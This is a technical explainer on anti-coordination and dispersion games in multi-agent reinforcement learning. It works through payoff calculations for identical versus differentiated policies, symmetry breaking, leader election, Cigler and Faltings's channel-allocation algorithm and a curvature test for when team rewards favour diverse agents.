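# Anti-coordination games in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the cost of identical policies

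## Anti-coordination games and how agents learn to play them

In an anti-coordination game, agents earn more when their choices differ. Examples include delivery robots dividing up addresses, radio transmitters picking channels, and drivers picking roads. An agent that makes the same choice as everyone else earns less or reduces what the whole group earns. In a coordination game, agents earn more when their choices match, as when drivers choose which side of the road to drive on.

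Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Practitioners usually train all the agents as copies of one neural network. These copies tend to choose the same actions, which helps in a coordination game and can hurt in an anti-coordination game.

### Two agents and two targets

Suppose two agents simultaneously pick target A or target B, without communicating. The team earns 1 if the agents cover both targets and 0 if they pick the same one. Both agents receive the same reward, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

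| Anti-coordination | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 1 | 0 |

The coordination game swaps the ones and zeros.

| Coordination | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks B | 0 | 1 |

Grenager, Powers and Shoham pointed out in *Dispersion Games* (2002) that these tables differ only in the names of one player's actions. Swapping the labels A and B for agent 2 alone turns one game into the other. This relabeling only works if agent 2 has information that identifies it as agent 2, which two agents lack if they follow the same rule and observe the same thing.

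In game theory, a strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A pure strategy puts all its probability on one action, and a mixed strategy spreads it over several. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) uses this standard definition. In games like these two, where the players are interchangeable, an equilibrium is symmetric if all players use the same strategy.

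The anti-coordination table has two pure equilibria: agent 1 picks A and agent 2 picks B, or the reverse. Neither is symmetric. Let p be the probability that agent 1 picks A and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected reward is then p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Agent 1 expects 1 − q from picking A and q from picking B, so it is willing to mix only when q = 1/2. By the same reasoning, agent 2 mixes only when p = 1/2. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore for both agents to pick A with probability 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 1/2, compared with 1 in the pure equilibria.

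The coordination table also has three equilibria, two pure and one in which each agent flips a fair coin. The pure equilibria are symmetric, with both agents going to A or both going to B. Two copies of one fixed rule can therefore collect the whole reward in this game, unlike in the anti-coordination game.

Nash equilibrium is a fairly weak test because it only rules out gains from one agent changing its policy alone. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they both drive the same way. If one taxi chooses by tossing a fair coin, the other can't change the expected payoff, so it is an equilibrium for both to toss coins. But if one taxi becomes even slightly more likely to choose home, the other strictly prefers work, and the expected payoff rises as the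 first becomes more likely to choose home and the second to choose work. This is a small case of symmetry breaking, in which agents that start alike come to act differently.

### When each agent wants the better role

In the target game, the agents don't care who goes where, but in Chicken their interests conflict. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can dare (drive on) or yield. In the table below, agent 1's reward comes first in each cell.

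| Chicken | Agent 2 dares | Agent 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1 yields | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

The pure equilibria are again the two outcomes in which the agents act differently, and with these payoffs they also give the highest total, 5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent dares with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4/3, which is less than the 2 each would get if both yielded. Agents in the target game only have to settle on one of two equally good arrangements, but in chicken each agent prefers the pure equilibrium in which it dares. A poor result in chicken may therefore come from this conflict, so it is weaker evidence that similar policies caused the problem.

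Biologists study the same game under the name hawk–dove, and one of their standard results is relevant to networks too. In replicator dynamics, a simple model of evolution, strategies that do better than average become more common. If a single population plays against itself, the only stable state is a mix of hawks and doves. If members of one population meet only members of another, the mix is unstable, and one population ends up all hawks and the other all doves. The payoffs are the same in both versions, but having two populations marks each player with a role ("owner" or "intruder", say) on which its behaviour can depend.

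### Many agents: dispersion games

With more than two agents, coordination and anti-coordination games are no longer relabellings of each other. Ten agents with ten actions each can all match in 10 ways and all differ in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, out of ten billion possible outcomes. Grenager and colleagues introduced dispersion games as the general class of anti-coordination games.

In a dispersion game, n agents choose simultaneously from the same k actions. An outcome is maximally dispersed if no agent could share its action with fewer other agents by switching. For example, five agents choosing among three actions are maximally dispersed when they split 2, 2, 1. A split of 3, 1, 1 doesn't qualify because an agent in the group of three could switch and share its action with one other agent instead of two. When there are at least as many actions as agents, maximal dispersion means that each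 agent has an action to itself.

Dispersion games have a weak and a strong definition, both of which assume that all agents rank the outcomes alike. A game is a weak dispersion game if every top-ranked outcome is maximally dispersed. It is a strong one if the agents also prefer any more dispersed outcome to any less dispersed one. One outcome is more dispersed than another if it can be reached from it by a series of single moves to less crowded actions. Grenager and colleagues give the example of three founders dividing the posts of chief executive, operations chief and finance chief, when one founder, Bob, would be a terrible chief executive. The best outcome still fills every post, so this is a weak dispersion game. It is not a strong one, because the founders would rather have Bob share the top job, leaving another post empty, than have him do it alone.

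Chicken falls outside both definitions because it lacks a common ranking. Grenager and colleagues sketched wider classes for such cases but did not formalise them. In one of their examples, a divorced couple both prefer the better of two parties but would rather not meet each other.

They also tested learning rules in a repeated dispersion game in which every agent used the same rule. Under one rule, which Steve Alpern had suggested, each agent starts with a random action. An agent that is alone on its action keeps it, and every other agent picks at random among the actions that either no agent or several agents chose. Averaged over 1,000 trials, the number of rounds to maximal dispersion grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Fictitious play, a classic rule in which each agent plays the best reply to its tally of past play, took exponentially many rounds. It often cycled without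 dispersing the agents until the researchers added small random disturbances to the agents' beliefs.

So agents with identical rules can separate. Alpern and Reyniers, in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, likewise show indistinguishable agents dispersing gradually without communication. This requires randomness, several rounds, and the ability to observe crowding. In a game played only once, agents have no chance to react to what they observe.

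### Learning with several agents

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly makes an observation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each action based on what it observes, and a randomised policy gives more than one action a positive probability. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its expected return. The target game is the special case with one step.

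A designer can give each agent an individual reward for its own result or give all agents the same team reward for their joint result. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers the team case. A team reward removes the conflict found in chicken but makes each agent's contribution harder to identify, because an agent that goes to a target that is already covered receives the same reward as the agent that covered it first.

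Amato writes the agents' joint policy as a product, π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), where hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far. Each agent draws its action independently, given its own history. If two agents each use a fair coin to choose between targets A and B, they pick the same target half the time. Amato also notes that at least one optimal joint policy is always deterministic. That result allows each agent a different policy ("agent 1 to A, agent 2 to B"), and it does not hold when all agents must use the same one.

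A single controller could assign the targets, but the number of joint actions it must consider grows exponentially with the number of agents. The most common arrangement is therefore central training with separate execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward. The simplest, REINFORCE, updates the network's weights ψ after each episode by ψ ← ψ + αγᵗG∇log π(a | h), where α sets the step size. This makes actions that preceded high returns more probable. In the target game, the gradient for p is 1 − 2q and the gradient for q is 1 − 2p. If p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, the gradients are +0.02 and −0.02, so p rises and q falls until each agent has its own target. If p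 and q are one shared number, they cannot separate. Later methods add a critic, a second network that steadies the updates by estimating the expected return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limits how far one update can move the policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two common multi-agent forms of PPO, independent PPO, in which each agent's critic uses only local inputs, and MAPPO, in which the critic uses information from all agents.

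Value decomposition estimates the value of a joint action by combining one value function per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them up: Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ). Training fits the sum to the team's return, and each agent then takes the action with the highest value in its own Qᵢ. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises, so the agents' individual best actions still form the joint action with the highest estimated value. These restrictions make both forms unsuitable for some games, including radio channel sharing. Choosing the highest-valued action is also deterministic, apart from exploration and ties, so two agents with the same value function and the same history choose the same action.

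### Shared networks and agent identifiers

Agents can each train a separate network with its own weights, or they can all use one network with shared weights. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces weight sharing to work by Tan in 1993, and its use with deep networks to two groups in 2017.

Agents usually share a network for practical reasons. A hundred separate networks have a hundred times as many weights as one of the same size, and each learns only from its own agent's experience, while a shared network learns from every agent's. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sharing as a standard approach to scale, because it reduces the experience needed and makes large populations trainable. Sharing also has a good record. Amato points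 out that the impressive results of independent PPO came from versions with shared networks, though versions without sharing can still do well.

The drawback, as Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) observe in *Prism*, is that agents that fully share a network often end up behaving alike. The common remedy is an agent identifier, a label added to each agent's observation so that the network can tell agents apart. The label is typically a string of zeros with a single one in the agent's own position. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such labels to let roles emerge under a shared network. Shared versions of MAPPO, VDN and QMIX also take the agent's index as input (*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2026).

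In principle, giving each agent an identifier removes the restriction entirely, as Terry and colleagues prove. If every observation carries a label unique to its agent, no two agents ever see the same input. A single policy can then read the label and do whatever that agent's own policy would have done, so a shared policy can represent any set of separate policies, including the best one. The proof establishes that such a policy exists, but whether training a network of limited size will find it has to be tested by experiment.

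### Four meanings of "the same policy"

Researchers may call two agents' policies "the same" and mean any of four things, which can come apart.

Whether agents share weights does not determine whether they behave alike. Two agents with the same weights can have quite different action probabilities if they are given identifiers. Separately trained networks can also send their agents to target A every time, even if they have no weights in common.

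Agents may have policies that give the same action probabilities for the same observation. Such policies are identical in the strict sense, whatever network produces them. The agents can still behave differently when they observe different things. Emmons and colleagues note that when agents share a strategy, what each one does depends on the state it is in.

Two agents with identical policies may choose the same action. They do so half the time if each flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, and always if their policies are deterministic and they receive the same observation.

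Agents with identical policies may end up in different places or in the same place. If two robots on opposite sides of a field both follow the rule "go to the nearest target", and each has a different target nearest to it, they end up at different targets. If the only target lies between them, they take different actions, one driving east and the other west, but reach the same spot.

In a covering task, the reward depends on which places the agents reach, while the choice between shared and separate networks determines only whether the agents share weights. Behavioural diversity, meaning how much agents differ in what they do, therefore has to be measured by comparing their actions or the places they reach, not their weights.

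## What identical policies can earn, by calculation

Two agents with identical policies and the same observation draw their actions independently from the same probabilities. For a game played once, this is enough to calculate the most they can earn. No training method can exceed that maximum while the agents have identical policies and the same observation.

In the two-target game, if both agents pick A with probability p, the expected team reward is 2p(1 − p). This equals 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)², which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. A policy that picks A nine times in ten earns 0.18, and a deterministic policy earns nothing.

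The limit of one half holds only when there are two actions. With m actions and a reward for any difference, the chance that both agents choose the same action is the sum of the squared action probabilities, which is smallest when all m actions are equally likely. The agents then differ with probability 1 − 1/m, so identical policies lose much less reward when there are more actions. This probability is two-thirds for three actions and nine-tenths for ten.

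In the coordination game, the expected reward is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 for a deterministic policy and reaches its minimum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. Identical policies therefore do worst at matching when they choose between the two actions with equal probability, which is how they do best at covering two targets.

### More than two agents

Suppose n agents must take n distinct actions, and the team earns 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. There are n! ways to assign the agents to the actions. If every agent independently picks action i with probability pᵢ, each assignment has probability p₁p₂…pₙ, so the chance of success is n!p₁p₂…pₙ. The probabilities add up to 1, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The best identical policy is therefore uniform choice, which succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ. That is 50% for two agents, 22% for three, about 9% for four and 0.24%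 for eight. Going from n agents to n + 1 multiplies the chance by (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, so in large teams each extra agent cuts the chance of success by almost two-thirds.

Much of this collapse comes from the all-or-nothing reward. Suppose instead that an action chosen by k agents gives each of them a reward of 1/k. The group's total reward then equals the number of occupied actions. Under uniform choice, a given action stays empty with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so each agent earns 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ on average. This is 0.75 for two agents and 0.66 for eight, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, as n grows. Uniform choice is again the best identical policy, because making two actions' probabilities more equal always raises the expected number of occupied actions. If all the agents deterministically pick the same action, each earns 1/n.

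Eight agents that each choose uniformly at random among eight actions occupy 5.25 of those actions on average. The same behavior earns them 66% of the possible reward under the sharing rule and 0.24% under the all-or-nothing rule. A figure for the reward lost to identical policies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reward rule.

Some tasks need exactly one agent to take a role, such as transmitting on a single radio channel. If each of n agents independently volunteers with probability p, the probability that exactly one volunteers is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This is highest when p = 1/n, where it equals (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The result is 1/2 for two agents and falls toward 1/e as n grows, so even a very large group succeeds about 37% of the time.

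### A team game with designated halves

In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a harsher game to show how much reward a team can lose when its agents share a policy. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Every other outcome earns 0.

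Separate policies can earn the maximum reward of 1 by fixing each agent's choice. With a shared policy that chooses 0 with probability θ, each of the two winning outcomes has probability θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ², so the expected reward is 2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². This reward increases with θ(1 − θ), so it is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. The best shared policy therefore earns 2/2ⁿ of the maximum, which is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten.

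The steepness depends on requiring particular agents to form each half. If any equal split would do, agents that each flip a fair coin would succeed with probability C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ, where C(n, n/2) counts the ways to choose half the agents. Ten agents would succeed about 25% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the original game.

The table gives the most that identical policies can earn in each of these games. Agents with different policies can earn 1 in all of them.

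| Agents | All on different actions | Average reward if k agents split 1 | Exactly one in a role | Designated halves | Any equal halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.684 | 0.422 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 0.0024 | 0.656 | 0.393 | 0.0078 | 0.273 |
| 16 | 0.0000011 | 0.644 | 0.380 | 0.000031 | 0.196 |

Kuba and colleagues describe their result as a limit on parameter sharing, but their proof makes the stronger assumption that every agent chooses 0 with the same probability θ. A shared network with agent identifiers could learn to output 0 for agents numbered up to n/2 and 1 for the rest, which would earn the full reward. The ratio 2/2ⁿ is a limit on identical policies, so it applies to shared networks only when nothing in their input distinguishes the agents.

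Experiments by Kuba and colleagues give some support to the claim that sharing a network hurts more in larger teams. Their method, HATRPO, gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one at a time in random order, with each update accounting for the earlier ones. They compared it with a shared-network version on two simulated robots, one with its body parts divided between two agents and the other among six. Sharing made training more variable and led to worse final policies, and the gap was larger with six agents. However, they tested only two tasks, and sharing also removed an assumption behind HATRPO's guarantee of steady improvement, so similar behaviour may not explain the whole loss. On StarCraft II combat tasks, shared-network methods won every game on most maps, and Kuba and colleagues concluded that separate networks were not necessarily needed there.

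### Stable against one agent, unstable against two

Emmons and colleagues studied a large class of games, in which all agents receive the same reward and some or all of the agents are interchangeable. A symmetric policy is locally best if the interchangeable agents can't raise the expected reward by making a small change together. They proved that every such policy is a Nash equilibrium, so even when agents with identical policies earn less than they could, no agent can raise the expected reward by changing its policy alone, however large the change.

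The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one agent could raise the team's reward by switching to some action a. Let every interchangeable agent shift a small probability ε to a. The chance that this changes exactly one agent's action is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes two or more is roughly proportional to ε². For small enough ε, the average gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes, so the joint shift improves the symmetric policy. This contradicts the assumption that the policy was locally best.

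The converse is false. In the coordination game, tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium but also the worst symmetric policy.

The theorem does not rule out gains when both agents change their policies together. In the two-target game, if each agent picks its target with a fair coin, neither can raise the expected reward by changing its policy alone. If both shift their probability of picking A by 0.1, the expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.48 when they shift in the same direction and rises to 0.52 when they shift in opposite directions. Agents with identical policies can only shift in the same direction.

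If training has reached a local symmetric optimum, Emmons and colleagues' theorem implies that a designer can't raise the reward by changing one agent's copy of the shared policy while holding the others fixed. This is a common idea for repairing a shared policy after training, but at least two agents have to change for the reward to rise.

They also showed that, outside some degenerate games, a locally best symmetric policy remains locally best once the agents are free to differ if and only if it is deterministic. If it is randomised, some small joint change improves it. The result can fail in degenerate games, as in their example where two agents each choose a, b or c. The team earns 1 if either agent chooses a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. Always choosing a is the best symmetric policy, and it is deterministic. But the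 reward rises if one agent moves a little probability to b and the other moves a little to c.

Giving every agent the same deterministic policy can also be sensible when different policies would earn more. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose a, and 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. With identical policies, their best chance at the higher reward is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which succeeds 39% of the time. Choosing a is therefore better unless the higher reward exceeds about 2.6. For small ε, the team earns only ε less by always choosing a than it could with different policies, and no small change to the robots' policies, even made jointly, would increase its expected reward.

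Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates test games, to see how often the best symmetric policy is randomised. They drew 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and made 20 attempts to find the best symmetric policy in each. The best policy they found was randomised, and so open to joint improvement, in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, but in none of the coordination games. Random payoff tables are a poor guide to how often real tasks have this problem, but they show that it isn't confined to specially built examples. In coordination games, single runs of the search often settled on a worse symmetric policy than the best available. Repeating the search from ten random starting points found the best known policy at least 87% of the time.

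### What can break symmetry

Agents with identical policies can exceed these limits only if they have different information or different histories. Agent identifiers directly provide different information, so one policy can send each agent to its own target.

Other observations may help if they differ between the agents often enough. Suppose each agent sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green, and the two lights differ with probability d. If both agents go to A on red and B on green, they succeed with probability d. If the lights are independent, d is 1/2, and the agents do no better than by flipping coins. If the lights usually match, the agents should ignore them and flip coins. The lights therefore raise the reward only if they differ more than half the time, as observations might for robots that start on opposite sides of a field. A signal that both agents see identically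 doesn't help at all, because the agents still face the original game for each value of the signal.

Agents with identical policies can also choose different actions if they move in order and later agents can see what earlier ones did. Both agents can then follow the rule "go to A if nobody has taken it, and otherwise go to B". This rule is deterministic, but something outside the policies has to decide who moves first. Without some such difference between them, identical deterministic agents can keep choosing the same action however long they interact.

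Computer scientists know this problem as leader election. Identical processors in a network exchange messages until exactly one becomes the leader and the rest become non-leaders. Two agents that could elect a leader could also solve the target game, because the leader could go to A and the other agent to B. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader in a network of indistinguishable processors such as a ring. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe the argument for a ring of four. Opposite processors start in the same state and stay in matching states, so if one becomes the leader, the one opposite does too. If none does, the algorithm never finishes.

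*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the general argument by induction. If two processors start a round in the same state and their neighbours are in matching states, they receive the same messages. A deterministic program then moves them to the same new state, so they also start the next round in the same state. Longer programs and more messages don't change this. By the same reasoning, two agents that follow the same deterministic policy and observe the same things clash in every round.

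Angluin's result rules out more than deterministic algorithms. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007) explains that her model lets any two neighbouring processors toss a coin that makes one the winner and the other the loser. One toss elects a leader when there are only two processors, but even with these tosses, no algorithm can elect a leader in bounded time without any chance of error on infinitely many network layouts. Random draws make election possible without that guarantee, a contrast that *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) also attributes to Angluin.

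### Keep or redraw

The target game becomes much easier for identical policies when the agents play it repeatedly and learn each round whether they clashed. Let both follow this rule:

1. In the first round, pick A or B with a fair coin.
2. If the agents differed in the last round, keep the same action.
3. If they clashed, flip the coin again.

Each new pair of flips differs with probability 1/2, so the agents take an average of 1/(1/2) = 2 rounds to separate, and they stay separated afterward. The chance that they have still not separated after t rounds is 1/2ᵗ, which is about 0.1% after ten rounds.

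Both agents run the same policy throughout, but its input includes the agent's own last action. After a clash, they have the same history, so they choose with the same probabilities. Once random draws separate them, one remembers picking A and the other remembers picking B, so the same policy keeps sending them to different targets.

The expected reward in round t is 1 − 1/2ᵗ, so over T rounds the agents earn T − 1 + 1/2ᵀ in total. However long the game lasts, this total is less than one round's reward short of what they would earn if a designer had fixed their targets in advance. Over ten rounds they average 0.90 per round, whereas identical policies without memory could average at most 0.50.

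The agents have to randomize their response to a clash. If both agents always switch after clashing at A, they clash at B and then at A again, forever. If each switches with probability s, they separate with probability 2s(1 − s), which is largest when s = 1/2.

In larger groups, the number of rounds needed to reach different actions depends on what each agent can observe. If eight agents all redraw until no two hold the same action, they need 8⁸/8!, or about 416, rounds on average. If agents can tell when they are alone on an action, they can use a much faster rule, like the one Grenager and colleagues tested, in which only the agents that clashed redraw.

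Itai and Rodeh used the same combination of random draws and feedback to elect a leader on a ring. All the processors know the size of the ring and start as active. In each phase, every active processor volunteers with probability 1/a, where a is the number of active processors, and messages travel round the ring so that every processor can count the volunteers. A single volunteer becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain active, and if there are none, the same processors try again. Two processors need two phases on average, as in the keep-or-redraw example. As the ring grows, the average approaches 2.44 phases, although each phase takes longer because messages have further to travel. If all the processors became active again after each failure, the average would approach e, about 2.72.

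Randomness is less useful when agents can learn little about one another. Itai and Rodeh proved that if the processors have no good estimate of the ring's size, no algorithm can find it and stop with a bounded chance of error. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies networks in which processors can detect that a message has arrived but can't read it. In some symmetric networks of this kind, no randomised algorithm that is sure to stop can elect a leader more than half the time, which is the same limit as in the one-shot target game.

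*On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2003; journal version 2005) compares deterministic programs that learn to coordinate with programs that can also use random bits. The paper proves that a bounded number of random bits increases what such programs can learn, and that a team of deterministic programs can't in general reproduce the advantage. The theorem concerns what programs can learn to coordinate with, not how much reward they collect, so it doesn't give a figure for the target game. It does show that random draws can help programs learn to coordinate as well as to differ.

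### Learning who gets which channel

*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2013) studies a harder case in which everyone wants the same role, as in chicken. The agents share radio channels, and an agent earns 1 if it transmits alone on a channel and 0 if it stays quiet. If several agents transmit on the same channel, all of them fail and each loses c.

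With two agents and one channel, the pure equilibria have one agent transmitting and the other staying quiet, so the channel is never wasted but one agent gets the entire payoff. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent transmits with probability 1/(1 + c), and the expected payoff is 0 because losses from collisions cancel out the gains. Identical policies can earn a little more than this. If c = 1 and both agents transmit with probability 1/4, each earns 1/8 on average, but this is not an equilibrium because each could gain by transmitting more often. Emmons and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this game because the agents receive individual rewards.

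A central device could avoid the problem by tossing a coin, then telling one agent to transmit and the other to stay quiet. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by ignoring its instruction. Cigler and Faltings wanted agents to reach one without a device that has any information about the game. They assumed only that all agents can observe the same changing number, such as a common clock or the decimal part of a stock price.

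Suppose there are N agents, C channels and K possible values of the signal, with at least as many agents as channels. Each agent keeps a table that lists, for each signal value, either a channel to use or an instruction to stay quiet. It starts with a random channel in every entry. When a signal value comes up, the agent follows its table and updates that entry:

- After a successful transmission, it keeps the entry.
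- After a collision, it changes the entry to "stay quiet" with probability p, and otherwise keeps it.
- If it stayed quiet, it listens to one random channel, and if that channel was free, it claims the channel for that signal value.

All the agents run the same algorithm with the same p. As in the keep-or-redraw example, their random responses to collisions separate them. The shared signal doesn't, since they all see the same value, but it lets them compete separately for each value, so that different agents can win at different times.

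With one channel and one signal value, the expected time to settle grows at most in proportion to log N/(p(1 − p)). The logarithm appears because each collision removes a fraction p of the competing agents on average, so it takes roughly log N collisions to leave one agent or none. If all the remaining agents give up at once, every agent finds the channel free and the contest restarts. A small p removes competing agents slowly, while a large p makes restarts more likely. For two agents and p = 1/2, the contest takes 2.5 rounds on average.

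With more channels and signal values, the bound is still polynomial, growing with the square of the number of channels and with K log K, where K is the number of signal values. The agents always end up with exactly one transmitter on each channel for every signal value. In simulations with 64 agents, the time to settle grew roughly linearly with the number of signal values. It was longest with as many channels as agents and shortest with half as many.

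Cigler and Faltings measured fairness with the Jain index, the square of the agents' average allocation divided by the average of the squared allocations. It equals 1 if all agents receive the same amount. With N agents, C channels and K signal values, each agent wins a channel for a given signal value with probability C/N, which gives an index of CK/(CK + N − C). With 32 agents, one channel and one signal value, one agent keeps the channel permanently and the index is 1/32, or 0.03. With 32 signal values it rises to 0.51, with 160 to 0.84 and with 1,024 to 0.97. More signal values make the allocation fairer but take longer, because the agents have to settle who gets each channel separately for every value.

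Agents can also share channels more fairly by taking account of what they already hold. In one variant, an agent that transmits for a larger share of the signal values is more likely to back off after a collision, which raised the Jain index in simulations. With half as many channels as agents, the agents settled about as quickly as with a fixed p. All agents still followed the same rule and differed only in their histories.

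In Cigler and Faltings's tests, two general-purpose learning algorithms also reached allocations without collisions, but they took longer and permanently gave the channels to the same C agents. The fast, fair sharing came from an algorithm designed for this game. Cigler and Faltings report that other researchers implemented their algorithm on a real wireless network, using the transmitted data as the signal, and achieved two to three times the throughput of random access.

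Learned conventions are fragile when agents forget them or new agents arrive. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the agents started together on a single channel, and the rest joined one by one after the earlier agents had settled. If newcomers initially transmitted for every signal value, the last quarter of agents to join got about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. If newcomers initially transmitted with a probability of one over the number of agents already there, they got about a fifth as much as the first quarter. Both figures are for the version with a fixed p, and the agents differed only in when they joined and how they began.

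With more signal values, agents share the channel more evenly, but they also have more to relearn after a restart. Cigler and Faltings simulated 32 agents on one channel, and in every round each agent had a small probability of losing its table and starting again. Random access by identical agents without memory succeeds about 37% of the time, the same 1/e as in the one-role game. Throughput fell to about that level when the restart probability per agent per round was around 1 in 1,000 with 32 signal values, and around 1 in 10,000 with 160.

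The algorithm assumes that agents are willing to back off. Where transmitting carries no penalty, a self-interested agent could keep transmitting until the others gave up, and the others would then be better off staying quiet. Cigler and Faltings suggest that a penalty for using the channel, such as the energy a transmission takes, could prevent this.

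## Which team rewards favour agents that behave differently

Each limit worked out so far applies to only one game. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) derived a test that covers a large family of team rewards. The test depends only on the shape of the reward function, so a designer can apply it before training any agents.

In their model, N agents each divide one unit of effort among M tasks. Effort might stand for troops, supplies or a robot's closeness to a goal. An inner function T converts the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the task scores into the team reward. For example, if T is the maximum, a task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it. If U is the minimum, the team reward is the lowest task score.

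Both functions must be symmetric, meaning that swapping two agents or two tasks leaves the result unchanged. Adding effort must also never lower the reward. That condition excludes the radio channels that Cigler and Faltings studied, where a second transmitter ruins the first one's transmission.

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward the team can earn when each agent chooses its own division of effort, minus the best it can earn when all agents must divide their effort the same way. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2025) instead measures how differently the agents behave.

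### Two agents and two targets

Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between targets A and B. Each target's score is the maximum effort that either agent gives it, and the team reward is the minimum of the two scores. If both agents give c to A and 1 − c to B, the team earns the smaller of c and 1 − c, which is highest at c = 1/2, where the reward is 1/2. If one agent gives everything to A and the other gives everything to B, both targets score 1 and the team earns 1. The heterogeneity gain is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

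Now suppose each agent has to put all its effort into one target, as in the two-target game. Agents with equal allocations go to the same target, so the other target scores 0 and the team earns 0. Agents that split up still earn 1, so the gain is 1.

The opposite game swaps the two functions, so the reward is the maximum over targets of the minimum over agents. Each target's score is the smallest effort any agent puts into it, and only the best target counts. The team earns 1 if all the agents go to the same target. Agents with equal allocations can do that, so the gain from behaving differently is 0.

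### The curvature test

The general test uses majorisation, which compares how uneven two lists of numbers are. If two lists have the same total, the first majorises the second when its largest entry is at least as big, its two largest entries add up to at least as much, and so on down the list. For example, (1, 0) majorises (0.7, 0.3), which majorises (0.5, 0.5).

A symmetric function is Schur-convex if making its inputs more uneven, with the total fixed, never lowers its value, and strictly Schur-convex if doing so always raises its value. It is Schur-concave if doing so never raises its value. The maximum is Schur-convex and the minimum is Schur-concave. The sum and the mean are both, because they depend only on the total.

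Many reward functions apply the same formula to each input and add up the results. Such a function is Schur-convex if the formula curves upwards, as squaring does, and Schur-concave if it curves downwards, as the square root does. The sum of squares is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), while the sum of square roots is 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5).

Amir and colleagues proved three results for teams of at least two agents that can divide their effort among at least two tasks. One covers rewards whose inner functions are strictly Schur-convex and whose outer function strictly increases with every task's score. Letting agents behave differently then raises the best achievable reward, unless identical agents can achieve their best reward only by putting all their effort into a single task.

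The proof starts from the best equal allocation and rearranges it so that each task keeps its total effort but receives it less evenly across agents. Suppose three agents each give 0.6 to one task and 0.4 to another, for totals of 1.8 and 1.2. If one agent instead gives everything to the first task, another gives everything to the second, and the third gives 0.8 and 0.2, the totals stay the same but both tasks' scores rise. When the inner function is a sum of squares, the scores rise from 1.08 and 0.48 to 1.64 and 1.04.

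A case with two agents shows why the exception is necessary. Suppose the inner function is a sum of squares and the outer function is a plain sum. The agents earn 2 whether they both work on one task or take one each, so the gain from behaving differently is zero. If the outer function instead adds the square roots of the scores, the agents still earn 2 by taking one task each, but at most 1.41 if their allocations are identical.

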